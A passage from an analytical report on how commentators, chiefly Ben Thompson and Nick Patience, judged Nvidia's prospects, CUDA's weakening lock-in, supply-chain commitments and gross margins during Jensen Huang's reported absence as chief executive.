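Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was also pessimistic, but he thought the decline had begun before the resignation. In *Obituaries* (Thompson, 2026), he gives three reasons why CUDA protects Nvidia less than it used to. Most developers now build on finished language models and never deal with the chip underneath. Anthropic had to learn to use Amazon's and Google's chips because those companies funded it, so its models don't depend on Nvidia. And language models now write software well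 enough to help customers switch.

Thompson considered Nvidia's networking and complete systems more durable, especially for governments, businesses and neoclouds that want their own data centers. He worried about supply because Huang had been, in his words, "a one-person coordination function" who persuaded reluctant Asian suppliers to expand together. A memory maker won't build a factory unless it believes the chips and data centers will be ready too, and Huang convinced companies that they would be.

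While Huang was away, Nvidia announced larger commitments with suppliers on 18 November, including Amkor, which packages chips, and Foxconn, which assembles servers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*. The suppliers were willing to go ahead without him, but he had probably prepared these deals, so they don't show that Kress could have arranged the next ones.

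Thompson expected trouble to appear in Nvidia's profit margins, and there is some sign of it. Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% this quarter, down from 74.8%. At the midpoint of that forecast, the drop is worth more than $4 billion on revenue of $130 billion. Discounts for customers with offers from AMD or Google would lower the margin, but so would expensive memory or the cost of starting production of a new system. If the margin keeps falling once Vera Rubin production is running steadily, Thompson's explanation will look stronger.

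His first and third reasons also apply to AMD. If AI makes it easy to move software between chips, a customer can leave AMD as easily as Nvidia, and all chipmakers will have to compete more on price and delivery. Nvidia is trying to strengthen its position in software and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which has helped AMD with kernels.

#### Nick Patience

Nick Patience, an industry analyst, was the most optimistic. He argued on 18 November that Huang's departure could be good for Nvidia and other AI companies. Unlike Patel and Thompson, he had seen Nvidia's record results and higher growth forecast.

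Those results support Patience on the short term, since Nvidia's products kept selling and it raised its forecast with Kress in charge. They don't settle his disagreement with Patel, who was worried about decisions Nvidia had yet to make. Patience also described the financial problems of neoclouds in the same newsletter, so he was optimistic about Nvidia's management but not about all of its customers.

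The board reversed course before anyone could see who was right about Nvidia without Huang. Thompson's forecast holds up best because most of it didn't depend on Huang's absence. AI will keep making software easier to move, and Google will keep selling TPUs, no matter who runs Nvidia.
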